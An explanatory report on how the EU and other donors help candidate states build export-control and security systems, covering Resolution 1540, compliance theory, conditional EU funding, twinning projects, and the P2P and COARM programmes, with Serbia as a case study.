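# Helping candidate states meet security and export-control standards before they join

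## Why do candidate states need help to meet security standards?

Some international bodies give their members access to sensitive technology, shared secrets or each other's markets, and admit a new state only once it can protect what it will receive. Many candidate states, meaning those that have applied or are preparing to join such a body, lack the laws, trained officials or equipment to meet the standard. Other governments therefore offer them capacity-building assistance, which is training, advice, equipment, software or money that helps a state's institutions do a job they cannot yet do well. The European Union helps countries that want to join it, mainly through its Instrument for Pre-accession Assistance (IPA) fund and through "twinning", in which officials from a member state work inside the candidate's matching office. The United States helps a wider group of countries through the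 State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security program (EXBS).

Existing members have a selfish reason to care about a newcomer's weaknesses. Dual-use items are goods, programs and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Most controlled items can move freely between EU member states, and only particularly sensitive ones, such as nuclear items, may need prior notice or authorisation, according to *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide to trade controls by the Chaudfontaine Group, a think tank of academics, company staff and public officials. A German firm can thus generally sell a controlled machine to a customer in another member state without an export licence. If that state's licensing office approves every application, the machine can leave the EU from there, however careful German officials are about direct exports. Sharing secrets carries a similar risk,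 because a document held by ten governments is about as safe as it is with the most careless of them.

### One shipment through a working system

Strategic trade controls are the laws, licences, border checks and prosecutions a state uses to control exports of arms and dual-use items. Several agencies share the work, and following a single shipment shows how their roles fit together. This example is invented, but its steps come from the Chaudfontaine Group's guide. A manufacturer in a candidate state gets an order for a five-axis milling machine from a trading company abroad. The buyer writes that the machine will make pump parts, but this kind of machine can also cut parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

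Officials can stop the machine only if a law allows them to. An act of parliament usually sets the scope of the controls and the penalties, and regulations add the licensing procedure and the list of controlled items. The law may be too narrow. If it covers only goods that cross the border, the manufacturer can freely email the design drawings or broker a sale between two other countries. Some states have no dedicated law. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reported in *1540er Issue #4* (2026) that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had enacted export-control legislation by March 2026.

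The manufacturer then needs a control list to find out whether the law covers this particular machine. The UK government's *Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025) sort dual-use items into ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, with machine tools under "Materials processing". The entries specify technical properties such as the number of axes and the accuracy of the cut, so one machine may need a licence when a similar-looking one does not. Any ministry can copy a foreign list, but it needs engineers to keep the list up to date as technology changes and to judge whether a given machine matches an entry, and a poorer state may not employ them.

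Suppose the machine is on the list. The manufacturer applies for a licence and attaches a technical description, the commercial invoice and an end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the machine and for what. Officials check that the file is complete. They also check the classification, because an exporter who describes a five-axis machine as a simpler one might escape control. South Korea has a separate agency to judge whether an item is strategic; other governments call on research institutes. An office with two clerks and no engineer to consult is likely to accept the exporter's own description.

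Licensing officers then check the buyer for warning signs, such as a distributor in a free trade zone, a company with almost no public record, an odd shipping route, or a purchase that makes no sense for the recipient country's industry. In this case the trading company has no factory and no website. The licensing office consults the ministries of defence and foreign affairs, customs and the intelligence service, and the intelligence service recognises the address from an earlier purchase for a missile programme. The office refuses the licence. A state without capacity could easily have held the same intelligence and still granted the licence, because its agencies had no secure way of sharing files or no habit of asking each other.

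The sales manager ships the machine anyway and declares it as ordinary workshop equipment. Customs officers cannot open every crate, so they select the risky ones by exporter, product code, destination and route, then compare the goods with the licence records. An officer who has never seen a five-axis machine, and whose computer does not connect to the licensing office, will see a crate of machinery with plausible papers. If the office had granted the licence, officials could later have visited the declared factory, or asked the authorities there, to confirm that the machine had arrived and stayed. Such checks require money for travel and a foreign partner willing to cooperate.

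After customs seizes the crate, investigators have to show that the manager knew about the refusal. They need emails, bank records and some grasp of the technology. A prosecutor then has to explain to a court why a false product description is more than a clerical slip. Penalties range from fines and the loss of licences to prison. If no prosecutor has ever brought such a case, or if the fine is smaller than the profit on one machine, exporters learn that little happens to those who ignore the earlier steps, and those steps become much less effective.

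The simplest outcome would have been for the manufacturer to refuse the order. Many firms would do so if they knew the rules, so governments visit companies, publish online tools for classifying products and encourage firms to set up compliance programmes. But officials must first know which companies to visit. The EU P2P Export Control Programme, through which the EU helps other countries build export-control systems, lists among its achievements that Thailand has identified which of its companies trade in dual-use items.

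Each step depends on the others, so a donor can pay for a good scanner or a good statute and change very little. According to UNODA's newsletter, officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 said that licensing procedures and control lists alone no longer show whether a system is effective, and that how well agencies carry them out matters just as much. It is much harder to verify from abroad whether a customs officer would stop an illegal shipment than whether a law exists.

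### What every state already owes

Candidate states, like all others, have had duties in this field since 2004. In *Resolution 1540* (2004), the UN Security Council used its power to bind all UN members and ordered states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means of delivering them, out of the hands of non-state actors such as terrorist groups. States must account for and physically protect related materials, police their borders, and maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and trans-shipment, with checks on end users and penalties for violations. The wording is softer on control lists and informing industry, where the Council "calls upon" states to act. The resolution recognises that some states may lack the legal infrastructure, experience or resources to comply, and invites states that are able to help to do so in response to specific requests. No state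 is obliged to help, and a state that receives no help must still comply.

The words "appropriate effective" are open to interpretation. The WTO notes that the resolution does not prescribe which export controls a state should follow, and the Chaudfontaine Group adds that the UN's checklists list the elements of a system but do not explain how to build one. The US State Department's fact sheet *The EXBS Program* (2008) cites a first UN review, from 2006, that found considerable weaknesses in national controls. In March 2026, members of the Security Council were still pointing to uneven capacities and limited access to technical assistance.

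Yet few states ask for help through the UN. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025), the Security Council body that follows up the resolution, reported in October 2025 that 185 states had submitted at least one report and eight had not. Forty-six states and twenty organisations were offering assistance, and in about a year the committee had received five requests for it. Part of the reason is that governments can get help directly from Washington or Brussels, and that the committee was short of staff. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* quotes delegates calling for an end to the political deadlock over its vacant expert posts. Some governments with weak controls may also be content to keep them weak.

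### Unable or unwilling

How much aid can achieve depends on why states fall short, which scholars of international law and politics have disagreed about for decades. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. More often, they thought, the text is unclear, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes time.

Chayes and Chayes argue that some promises take more capacity to keep than others. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But to cut sulphur dioxide emissions, a government must change the behaviour of power stations and motorists, which takes legislation, technical judgment, competent officials and money. Export controls require the same resources and skills. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers even in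 the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably greatest. Their best evidence for the value of help comes from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Four years after it was signed, only about half of the member states had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, and an expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical assistance.

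There is less evidence for the broader claim that wilful breach is rare. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they offer states' good faith as a useful working assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that this doesn't show much. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and may comply mostly because those treaties require little of them. The paper gives the example of a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestra with less practice may have chosen easier pieces. Downs and colleagues call an agreement "deep" to the extent that it makes states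 act differently from how they would have acted without it.

The paper then uses a model of two states, each charging a 100 percent tariff, to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Both states gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut grows, this temptation rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the model, only the prospect of retaliation deters cheating. Sustaining a 5 percent cut requires retaliation that lasts two periods. The largest sustainable cut is about 37 percent, and it requires a threat to retaliate forever. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't apply to export controls, but the need for stronger enforcement as commitments deepen does.

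For more than two decades, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. After 1978 they required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. The new rule was easier to check, which Chayes and Chayes would have expected to help. But port authorities could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Some cases are also hard for Downs and colleagues to explain, including the deep cuts in nuclear and conventional arms at the end of the Cold War, which had no enforcement provisions. They attribute those cuts largely to the collapse of the Soviet system.

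Neither side was writing about candidates for membership, but it is fairly clear what each would expect. Suppose a candidate's government wanted to stop the export of the milling machine but allowed it because nobody there could read the technical description. Chayes and Chayes would predict that training and engineers would solve most of the problem, and that threats would add little. Downs and colleagues could agree that the aid makes compliance possible. They would add that a capable licensing office still has to refuse profitable orders, and would want to know what happens to the state if it stops refusing them.

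In the second candidate, the government understood what the machine was and wanted the sale. More training would not change that motive. Such a government may accept the scanners, pass the model law and keep approving its favoured exporters, with the approvals better documented. Chayes and Chayes would regard the case as unusual and would rely on persuasion and scrutiny by other members. Downs and colleagues doubt that technical assistance can remove political incentives to cheat, and they raise the possibility of restricting membership to states that will seldom need to break the rules. They admit that they do not know whether a body must choose between being large and being strict.

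Conditionality, which means making membership or money depend on the candidate meeting stated requirements, is the obvious tool for the second case. It gives an unwilling government a reason to comply, as the certificate did for tanker owners, but it cannot supply an engineer to a willing government that has none. It is also strongest before admission, because afterwards the body can no longer withhold entry and needs some other penalty if the government's interest fades. Because aid and conditionality address different problems, a body that admits many kinds of candidate will probably need both.

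In practice, it is hard to tell a candidate that cannot meet the standard from one that does not want to. Both have an understaffed licensing office and no prosecutions, and the unwilling government has a strong incentive to claim that it lacks resources, because the claim brings it money and more time. Someone has to look closely enough to decide which kind of candidate it is. In this report, the assessor judges whether a candidate meets the standard, and the helper assists the candidate in meeting it. One institution may do both, and after two years inside the licensing office, the helper may well know more about the government's intentions than any visiting assessor.

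The same two roles would arise in a proposed joint AI lab, which several governments would own and oversee and which would develop the most advanced AI systems. Its members would have to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copied the weights from the least secure member would have the model.

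## How does the EU prepare candidates for membership?

To join the European Union, a candidate must adopt and apply the acquis, the body of EU law that binds every member. Negotiators split the acquis into chapters on subjects such as customs, agriculture and justice, and close a chapter only when the candidate has met its benchmarks. All existing members must agree before a new state can join.

The EU helps candidates prepare for membership by providing money and people, mostly officials from member states. It increasingly releases the money only after a government has carried out agreed reforms.

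### Where the money comes from

Phare, the EU's first programme of aid for future members, began in 1989 as support for Poland and Hungary and later covered the other central and eastern European applicants. By the early 2000s the EU was spending about €1.5 billion a year through it. The Instrument for Pre-accession Assistance (IPA) replaced Phare and several smaller programmes in 2007. The current round, IPA III, runs from 2021 to 2027 with a budget of about €14.2 billion and pays for twinning in the Western Balkans and Turkey. A separate EU fund for neighbouring and developing countries pays for twinning in Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia.

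Under Phare and IPA the EU has mostly paid for projects, such as a training course or a new database. A project like that can finish on time and on budget even if the candidate's parliament never passes the law that would make it useful. In 2024 the EU started two funds that give governments money only after they complete reforms agreed with Brussels.

The smaller of these is the Reform and Growth Facility for the Western Balkans, worth €6 billion for six countries. According to the European Commission's *Reform and Growth Facility Western Balkans*, each government writes a Reform Agenda, a list of reforms divided into steps with deadlines. The Commission approves it after the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, assesses it positively. At least half of the money goes to investment projects, and the rest to the governments' treasuries as loans. Twice a year, governments report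 on their progress and ask for payment. The Commission then checks the steps and whether the government has repealed or suspended earlier reforms, as its spokesperson explained in WeBalkans' *Growth Plan for the Western Balkans*. Moldova has a similar fund. It received €189 million for 24 steps, some of them on cybersecurity, according to *Commission delivers additional €189 million under the Reform and Growth Facility*, a release from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

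The Ukraine Facility is much larger, with more than €50 billion in grants and loans for 2024 to 2027. Most of it depends on the Ukraine Plan, the government's list of reforms for recovery and EU membership. In July 2026 the Council added €8.3 billion for that year and asked for more reforms in return (EEAS, *Council amends Ukraine Plan to reflect more than €8 billion*, 2026). DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, counts 173 steps in the revised plan, up from 146, and Ukraine must finish them all by the third quarter of 2027.

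Some steps are much easier to prove than others. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1204* (2026) lists the evidence behind a payment to Ukraine in May 2026. One step was to adopt a three-year strategy for managing the national debt. Ukraine sent a summary, the cabinet resolution and the strategy itself, and the Commission checked that the text covered the three required topics. Another step was to finish vetting half of the judges whose vetting was still pending in September 2016. A ministry can write a strategy in a few months, perhaps with hired help, but vetting judges requires a working vetting body. Similarly, a government could prove that it had adopted an export-control list by sending a copy, but it would need something like a test shipment to prove that customs officers apply the list.

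### When a reform is late

When a government misses a step, the EU withholds the money for that step and pays the rest. By May 2026 Ukraine had completed eleven of the twenty steps due for its seventh instalment, so the Council of the European Union paid €1.77 billion of it. In the same decision the Council released another €1.18 billion that had been withheld from the fifth and sixth instalments, because Ukraine had since completed three of the four overdue steps.

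A government that takes too long loses the money permanently. RRR4U, a consortium of Ukrainian analysts who monitor the plan, warned that Ukraine risked losing about €0.3 billion this way because it had gone almost a year without filling the vacant posts at its High Anti-Corruption Court (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

The Commission softened this method in April 2026. Ukraine can now offset a late step with one it finishes early. Ukraine had already completed four steps from later instalments, so the Council reduced the amount it was withholding by €392.5 million. The Council reasoned that Russian attacks were disrupting parliament and straining the civil service. Before giving such credit, it has to consider why the late steps are late and how important they are compared with the early ones.

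That rule seems reasonable for a country at war, but it makes the payments less predictable, and ministers in Brussels now have to decide whether Ukraine was unable or unwilling to act. A government could also put off a painful reform by bringing forward an easy one, unless the Council compares them strictly. According to Kyiv Post's *EU Approves €2.8B Ukraine Facility Payment* (2026), RRR4U counted fifteen overdue steps at the start of May, with up to €4.5 billion at stake.

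ECDPM, a think tank that studies EU policy towards other countries, considers the conditions "genuinely effective". It cites the fourth instalment, which the EU paid only in part, as evidence that the threat to withhold money is real. It attributes the conditions' effectiveness to Ukraine's dependence on EU money, its part in designing the reforms and its hope of joining. But the dependence also limits the EU, because Ukraine might struggle to keep its administration running during the war if the Council withheld too much. The May decision cites the country's urgent financing needs as a reason to pay quickly. In November 2026 the Council approved the largest payment so far, just under €8 billion, after Ukraine completed more than twenty steps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU announces record €8 billion aid for Ukraine amid reform demands* (2026).

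The EU risks less by withholding money in the Western Balkans. On 20 May 2026 North Macedonia received €65.7 million, Albania €49 million and Montenegro €44.2 million. Kekic (2026) reported in *EU disburses Western Balkans funds, Serbia left out on unmet criteria* that Serbia got nothing because it had not met its conditions. The money moves slowly. The three successful countries had received about €444 million in total since the fund began, according to EEAS's *Commission releases €49 million to Albania under EU Growth Plan*, and the Commission expects every project to finish by the end of 2027.

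Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, warned that Serbia could lose access to up to €1.5 billion over changes to its judicial laws, according to bne IntelliNews' *Western Balkans risk losing €700mn in EU funds over delayed reforms*. The Commission can also give one country's money to another. *Growth Plan funding to be redirected towards reform leaders*, from BCSDN, a network of Balkan civil society groups, describes an expected shift of funds from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia and Kosovo to the three countries that had made the most progress. A threat to redirect money is easier to carry out, since the EU spends the same total and some governments gain. It may still fail to persuade Serbia's government, because Serbia relies on EU money far less than Ukraine does, and a government that badly wants a particular law may accept the loss.

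These funds end in 2027 with the EU's current seven-year budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed merging IPA and the EU's other main external funds into a single instrument called Global Europe, worth about €200 billion from 2028 to 2034. About €43 billion of that would go to candidates and the EU's other European neighbours. The Commission also proposed up to €100 billion for Ukraine outside the normal budget limits, and it wants payment for completed reforms to become the usual way of funding candidates. The member states must agree unanimously on the overall budget and the European Parliament must consent, so the final sums may differ.

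### A twinning project from start to finish

The EU has run twinning projects since 1998. A member-state official, called the Resident Twinning Adviser, works full-time in the partner country's office, and colleagues from home make shorter visits to train staff, draft rules and work through cases. A project lasts up to three years, and advisers stay for 18 months on average. The European Commission's *Twinning Manual* (2022, last corrected in 2026) sets out the rules.

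Albania, for example, is preparing a project to help it close the negotiating chapter on agriculture. To do so, it needs an independent agency to pay out EU farm subsidies and a working system of databases and inspections to check farmers' claims. The European Commission's *Pipeline of Twinning projects* (2026) gives the project a budget of €2 million and a launch date in the last quarter of 2026, so no member-state partner has a record of work on it yet, and it has no results. The daily work of checking subsidy claims is similar to that of border security. Officials in both fields compare declarations with records, pick out the suspicious ones and go to inspect.

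The partner country's office, in this case the Albanian agriculture ministry, writes the "fiche", which describes the job. It sets out the current situation, the results that the partners must achieve, the indicators, the timetable and the maximum grant. The EU's delegation in the country helps with the draft and collects comments from other Commission staff, which takes about fifteen working days. Consultants who help to write the fiche may not take part in the call that follows. The partners can rearrange their activities later, but they cannot substantially change the mandatory results.

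The fiche then goes to contact points in all the member states, which normally have eight weeks to respond. A member state can make one proposal, alone or with others. The proposal must name the adviser and the project leader, a senior official who supervises the work while keeping a job at home. Officials who approach the Albanian ministry about the project during the selection risk exclusion.

The partner country helps choose the winning team. Each team has about 45 minutes to present its proposal, including up to five for its ambassador, and then answers questions for half an hour. If the EU delegation manages the contract, it can hold two of the three votes, and the partner's office holds the third. Where a national contracting office manages EU funds, all the voting members come from the partner's administration and the delegation can at most observe. The delegation can stop the procedure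 if it discovers an irregularity. Officials will probably cooperate more readily with an adviser they have chosen, but a government that wants as little change as possible could choose the team that seems least demanding.

The European Commission's deadlines allow a long wait between a call for proposals and the first training course. If the Albanian call went out on 1 December 2026, proposals would be due in late January 2027, and the winner would normally hear by late February. The partners would then have three months to sign the contract and start the project, and the adviser could take up to two more months to arrive, possibly until late July. The Latvian Ministry of Finance is stricter in its guidance and expects the adviser within three months of the result. Activities must begin within three months of the adviser's arrival, so the first training course might take place in October,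 almost eleven months after the call. Launch dates can also slip. In May 2026 the Commission planned to launch another Albanian project, on public procurement, in the third quarter. By July its *Pipeline of Twinning projects* (2026) listed the launch for the third or fourth quarter.

Within six weeks of arriving, the adviser drafts a work plan with the partner's staff for at least the first six months. The plan describes the starting position, sets targets and names the people responsible for each activity. For the Albanian agency, a target might be the number of inspectors who can check a farm without help. Every three months, a steering committee reviews progress and extends the plan. Its members include both project leaders, the adviser, the adviser's local counterpart and the authority that manages the contract. If they cannot agree on a plan, they meet again within fifteen days, and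 if a third meeting fails, the project ends.

### Who pays, and who answers for the results

The EU reimburses the adviser's home office in full for salary and social contributions. The adviser can also receive a daily allowance, up to €1,000 a month for housing if the family comes too, and up to €18,600 a year in school fees for each child. Home offices receive a flat daily fee for the visiting experts. The European Commission sets the same fee for every member state so that differences in national pay do not affect the quality of the experts, and no member state may make a profit.

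The partner country pays its own staff and provides free offices and meeting rooms. Twinning projects can teach customs officers which crates to open, but they do not normally buy equipment. The budget can cover small essential supplies, but purchases of goods may not exceed €20,000 in total, which is too little for a cargo scanner. Private experts may cost at most €5,000 for each mandatory result.

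Member states may not hand the main work to private firms, because the purpose is to send people who do the same job at home. The adviser must act "solely in the interest of" the partner's administration and the EU, and cannot make commitments for either. Advisers may not disclose unpublished information without permission, even after they leave, or express personal opinions about the work in public. These rules would matter a great deal in an export-licensing office, where an adviser might see company secrets and intelligence about buyers. However, advisers should give the EU delegation their views if it asks for them to help monitor projects or prepare political talks with the government. Local officials who know this may be more careful about what they let the adviser see.

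Both administrations commit to results as well as activities. The partner has to fund its reforms, supply the staff and keep the new system running afterwards. But the grant goes to the member state, and if a project ends early without the mandatory results, the Commission may ask for all the money back. A Spanish ministry could in principle lose a €2 million grant because Albania's parliament had not passed a law. This gives member states a good reason to check a partner's commitment before they apply. It also gives them a reason to prefer results they can deliver themselves, such as an inspection handbook, over less certain ones, such as a fall in false claims.

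After the activities end, the partners have three months to submit a final report and an auditor's check of the spending. The partner whose staff were trained should then try to keep them in their posts, for example through incentives or written agreements. This may be difficult because an inspector who has learned to use a new database is also more attractive to private employers.

An official from a member state that did not take part in the project later visits to see what has lasted. The European Commission's *What is Twinning?* puts this review 6 to 12 months after the project, while the manual allows up to 15 months, both before and after the 2026 correction. The reviewer has some independence, but the project's own adviser should always take part, and others who worked on it may join the team. The reviewer compares the office with its condition at the end of the project. This comparison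 is a good way to check whether the inspectors are still there and still follow the new procedures, but it is less useful for judging whether the project was worth €2 million.

### Shorter visits and hired consultants

For tasks too narrow to need an adviser for 18 months, the EU offers Twinning Light, which sends officials only on short visits. TAIEX (Technical Assistance and Information Exchange) is for even smaller questions. For example, a ministry that wants to know how other countries organise inspections can ask for an expert mission, a workshop or a study visit, which usually lasts a few days. The EU also hires private consultants through ordinary public tenders.

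| | Who does the work | How long it lasts | Money | What they must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twinning | Member-state officials, one of them resident | Up to 3 years | €1 million to €2 million in recent Albanian plans | Mandatory results, shared with the partner |
| Twinning Light | Member-state officials on short visits | Up to 8 months, exceptionally 10 | Up to €250,000 | Specific results, shared with the partner |
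| TAIEX | Mostly member-state officials | Usually a few days | Costs of the event | Advice or training |
| Consultants | Private experts | Set by the contract | Contract price, including profit | Services listed in the contract |

Consultants are easier to hire for specialised technical work and do not have to return to a government job. But few have had to refuse a licence to an angry exporter and defend the decision to a minister. An official who has done so can explain how to handle it. However, officials tend to know one country's system very well and may recommend it where it does not fit. The European Commission partly guards against this by expecting the partner to choose the type of administrative system it wants before twinning begins.

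A candidate that wanted to stop the illegal export of a milling machine might use all of these. A TAIEX expert could spend three days showing licensing officers how to read the technical description. A twinning team could spend 18 months getting the licensing office, customs and the intelligence service to consult each other. A private company would probably have to supply the scanner and the software that connects their files under a separate contract.

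The hardest offices to help are those with almost no staff to teach. The European Commission expects a twinning partner to have enough staff, well-advanced reforms and the support of its political leaders. These conditions make sense, because advisers need colleagues to work with. But a licensing office with two clerks and no engineer may have to hire people before it qualifies for a twinning project, even though it needs help more than most.

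## How does the EU help candidates control their exports?

The EU runs two export-control programmes, both outside IPA. The Partner-to-Partner programme (P2P) for dual-use items works worldwide, and most candidates take part. A smaller project, COARM, covers arms exports and gives candidates special attention. Both mainly lend officials and other specialists for a few days at a time.

### What a candidate must adopt

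Regulation (EU) 2021/821 is the main EU law on exports of dual-use items. Expertise France's *European Union “Partner-to-Partner” Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods* explains that the regulation sets common rules and a common control list and applies directly in every member state. National parliaments therefore do not have to pass it again. Much of the list comes from the international export-control regimes, informal groups of supplier states such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Commission revises the list every year.

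Until a candidate joins, its parliament must write rules similar to the EU's into national law, and a ministry must keep the national list up to date with the EU's. The Regulation takes over on the day of accession, but it does not create a licensing office. Andrea Viski of King's College London points out in Michel and Lehofer's 2017 collection, *Incentives of Europe for Non-Proliferation Outreach Activities*, that even existing members apply the Regulation differently.

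Arms exports fall under Common Position 2008/944. Each member state decides on its own licences but must test every application against eight criteria, including human rights in the destination country and the risk that someone will divert the weapons. Member states must also try to persuade other arms-exporting countries to apply the criteria. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/208* (2025) cites this duty as one reason to fund training abroad.

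In the accession negotiations, dual-use controls belong to chapter 30, on external relations, along with trade policy and development aid. Arms exports belong to chapter 31, on foreign, security and defence policy. A candidate negotiates its export controls under two chapters, although the same few officials may handle both.

### The programme for dual-use items

P2P began in 2004 as a pilot project in South East Europe, under the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The European Union says the pilot covered four countries, while van der Meer and Lehofer, in their chapter of the 2017 collection, count three. BAFA, the German office that licenses exports, took over in 2006 and was working with 28 countries by 2011. In 2015 a group led by Expertise France, the French government's agency for technical cooperation, began running most of the work. Expertise France does not license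 exports, so it brought in the French and Swedish licensing authorities, French and Belgian customs, a British nuclear laboratory and two universities.

The EU P2P Export Control Programme lists 51 countries and territories, eight of which are official EU candidates. Turkey, also an official candidate, is not on the list. The programme's current phase runs from December 2023 to the end of 2026 and has a budget of €6 million from the EU fund for neighbouring and developing countries. If the programme divided its budget equally, each place would get less than €40,000 a year. By comparison, the twinning project on farm subsidies in Albania has a budget of €2 million.

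The EU considers other factors besides need when it chooses its partners. Caponetti's *Looking for the correlation between EU international trade policy and its dual-use* lists the criteria, which include a country's importance to EU security and trade, its dual-use industry and its willingness to cooperate. Candidates do well on most of these and, unlike Thailand or Peru, have a reason to adopt EU rules because they want to join.

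The programme and the partner country's government first write a roadmap together. Lawyers then help draft or update the country's export-control law. Moldova has updated its dual-use law with the programme's help. More than 17 partner countries have adopted some version of the EU control list, which van der Meer and Lehofer consider the EU's biggest advantage over other donors. The list gives a ministry with no engineers a tested text that companies abroad already know.

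The programme also trains licensing officers, customs officers and investigators. In table-top exercises, officials from several agencies talk through an invented case, such as the milling machine in the crate, and work out who should have told whom. Some courses teach local officials to run the training themselves, and others are online. The programme also helps governments find out which companies make or trade in dual-use items, and explains the rules to those companies.

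The EU has made much less use of resident experts than of visiting trainers. BAFA posted long-term experts to Jordan and Kazakhstan under a project that began in 2015, but neither country is a candidate. Viski attributes the small number of postings to the EU's limited budget. A visiting trainer can teach an officer how to recognise a five-axis machine but will probably not be there when a minister asks why a licence is taking so long, whereas a resident twinning adviser might be.

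### The project on arms exports

The COARM project is named after the working group on conventional arms exports, where member states' officials meet in Brussels. In January 2025 the Council gave the project €2.1 million for three years and again chose BAFA to run it. The previous phase had €682,464 for fourteen months, according to SEESAC's *Promotion of Effective Arms Export Controls (COARM VI) (BAFA)*, so the yearly budget has grown by about a fifth. The project covers 23 countries, plus Belarus, whose participation remains suspended.

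The Council's decision sets out separate activities for the eight candidates on the list. Officials can take a course on how to teach and how to preserve what their office knows when people leave. They then organise training for their own customs officers or companies, while BAFA mentors them and pays for outside expertise where they need it. Candidates also host officials from other countries, and explaining their own system to visitors will probably help them notice where it does not work. In autumn 2024, before the current phase, a group from Mongolia, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan visited Tirana, and another from the same countries visited Sarajevo that December.

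Any partner can also ask for remote help, including advice on classifying a particular item. This could be very useful to the office with two clerks and no engineer, because BAFA could find someone to read the milling machine's technical description. But the office would first have to notice that the description needed checking, and it would need permission to share a company's papers with foreigners.

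Since February 2026, BAFA has also had to send the EEAS and the Commission a yearly report on the ability of each country it helps to control arms transfers. The report covers the country's law, its checks on end users, and whether officials can judge each application against the eight criteria. It should also cover whether the controls extend to brokers and to technology sent by email. The Council asks for information on enforcement cases only "where available", although prosecutions would be some of the best evidence that a system works. When the project ends, BAFA and the EEAS will jointly assess the impact of BAFA's work.

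### Serbia

Serbia has a sizeable arms industry and takes part in both programmes. Under COARM, BAFA held an event for Serbian defence companies in Belgrade on 11 September 2024. Four months earlier, the project ran a three-day workshop in Sarajevo for the Western Balkans and Eastern Europe. In the current phase, Serbian officials can also train as trainers and ask for help with individual cases.

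By November 2025, Serbia had opened only one of the two chapters on external relations, chapter 30, according to the EU Delegation to Serbia's *Serbia 2025 Annual Report Economic Aspects* (2025). BAFA was therefore explaining arms-export rules to Serbian companies before the EU and Serbia had begun to negotiate the chapter that contains them. Starting early makes sense because companies and officials need years to get used to such rules. But the EU has less leverage over a chapter it has not opened, since it has not yet set the benchmarks for closing it.

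Serbia's association agreement with the EU, in force since 2013, does not mention export controls. Caponetti found that the agreements with Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine all do. Georgia, for example, has promised an effective national system with penalties for violations. The omission may matter little in practice. Caponetti found that EU help had achieved much the same in Kazakhstan, which has such a clause in its agreement, as in Jordan, which does not.

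The Commission judges Serbia's preparations in a yearly report. It adopted the latest set of reports on 4 November 2026 (*2026 Enlargement Package shows that reform commitment delivers progress towards EU membership*, 2026). For each chapter, the Commission rates the candidate's overall preparation on a five-step scale, from "early stage" to "well advanced", and the past year's progress on a six-step scale that starts with "backsliding".

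These ratings are too broad to show what the training achieved. A country could earn "moderately prepared" in chapter 30 with a good trade policy and a weak licensing office, or the other way round. The written assessment adds detail, but it is short. In the European Commission's *Serbia report 2025* (2025), all of chapter 30 takes up about a page. A member state wanting more detail on arms exports could ask to see BAFA's yearly account, which the Council's decision does not require anyone to publish.

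Serbia's government also risks little money if it ignores the advice. The EU can hold back a payment from the Growth Facility, as it did in May 2026. But P2P and COARM mostly provide training, and losing that would matter little to a government that doesn't want export controls. Van der Meer and Lehofer suggested in 2017 that the EU could make some of its development aid depend on progress with export controls when a partner falls far behind.

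### Too many workshops

The introduction to Michel and Lehofer's collection describes a growing "fatigue" with this help among both trainers and recipients. Competition between the EU and the United States made it worse, because they offered activities that were often similar and sometimes identical. Van der Meer and Lehofer add that donors kept approaching the same institutions, so the same people attended course after course and some were "over-trained". Training also takes staff away from their work. If a licensing office has only two clerks and both attend a two-day workshop, it can't process licences on those days.

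These accounts come from people who had taken part in the programmes for years and had little reason to exaggerate the problem. However, they did not survey the recipients, and their accounts do not show how many countries it affected. Besides duplication, they blame governments that lacked the will to cooperate, agencies that did not trust each other, and reforms that were too slow in some countries for the training to be of much use.

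Viski's comparison shows how similar the courses could be. BAFA divided its work into law, licensing, customs, awareness and sanctions. EXBS, the US programme, used law, licensing, enforcement, outreach to industry and coordination between agencies. An official in both programmes could be taught about licensing twice and still come away with two different ideas of what a complete system contains. The EU's own programme could also confuse its partners, since a new contractor might use a new method.

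Viski puts the EU's spending on these projects at about €7 million over two or three years. The US program EXBS had $58.7 million in 2016 alone, although this also paid for border security and equipment. It made little sense for the EU to spend its smaller budget on the same seminars.

The EU responded by adopting a new method for planning its help, called W3H, on which the Chaudfontaine Group has since published its guide. Governments use it to work out why they need controls, who should be responsible for them, what to control and how. Trainers used to work through the five headings in every country. Now they first study the country's situation and agree on the roadmap with its government, which should make it easier to leave out courses that officials have already taken.

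Van der Meer and Lehofer proposed that the EU go further by making seminars the exception, keeping more experts in partner countries for longer, and having officials from the most advanced partners mentor their neighbours. Mentoring has become part of COARM, but seminars are still common in both programmes, and COARM's workshops for individual countries normally last two days. The new method also allows a government that helps to choose the topics to ask for advice on its control list every year and never for help with prosecutions. A trainer who depends on invitations may not want to insist on covering prosecutions.

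Even with better planning, the EU cannot prevent duplication unless it knows what the US plans to do. Officials from the Commission and the US government meet regularly, in their capitals and in partner countries. In 2017 Viski judged that their joint group on export controls had achieved less than a similar group on nuclear smuggling, which also includes the International Atomic Energy Agency. She suggested that export controls are a broader subject and lack a comparable international body to bring donors together. The Council's 2025 decision leaves BAFA to coordinate with other donors case by case.

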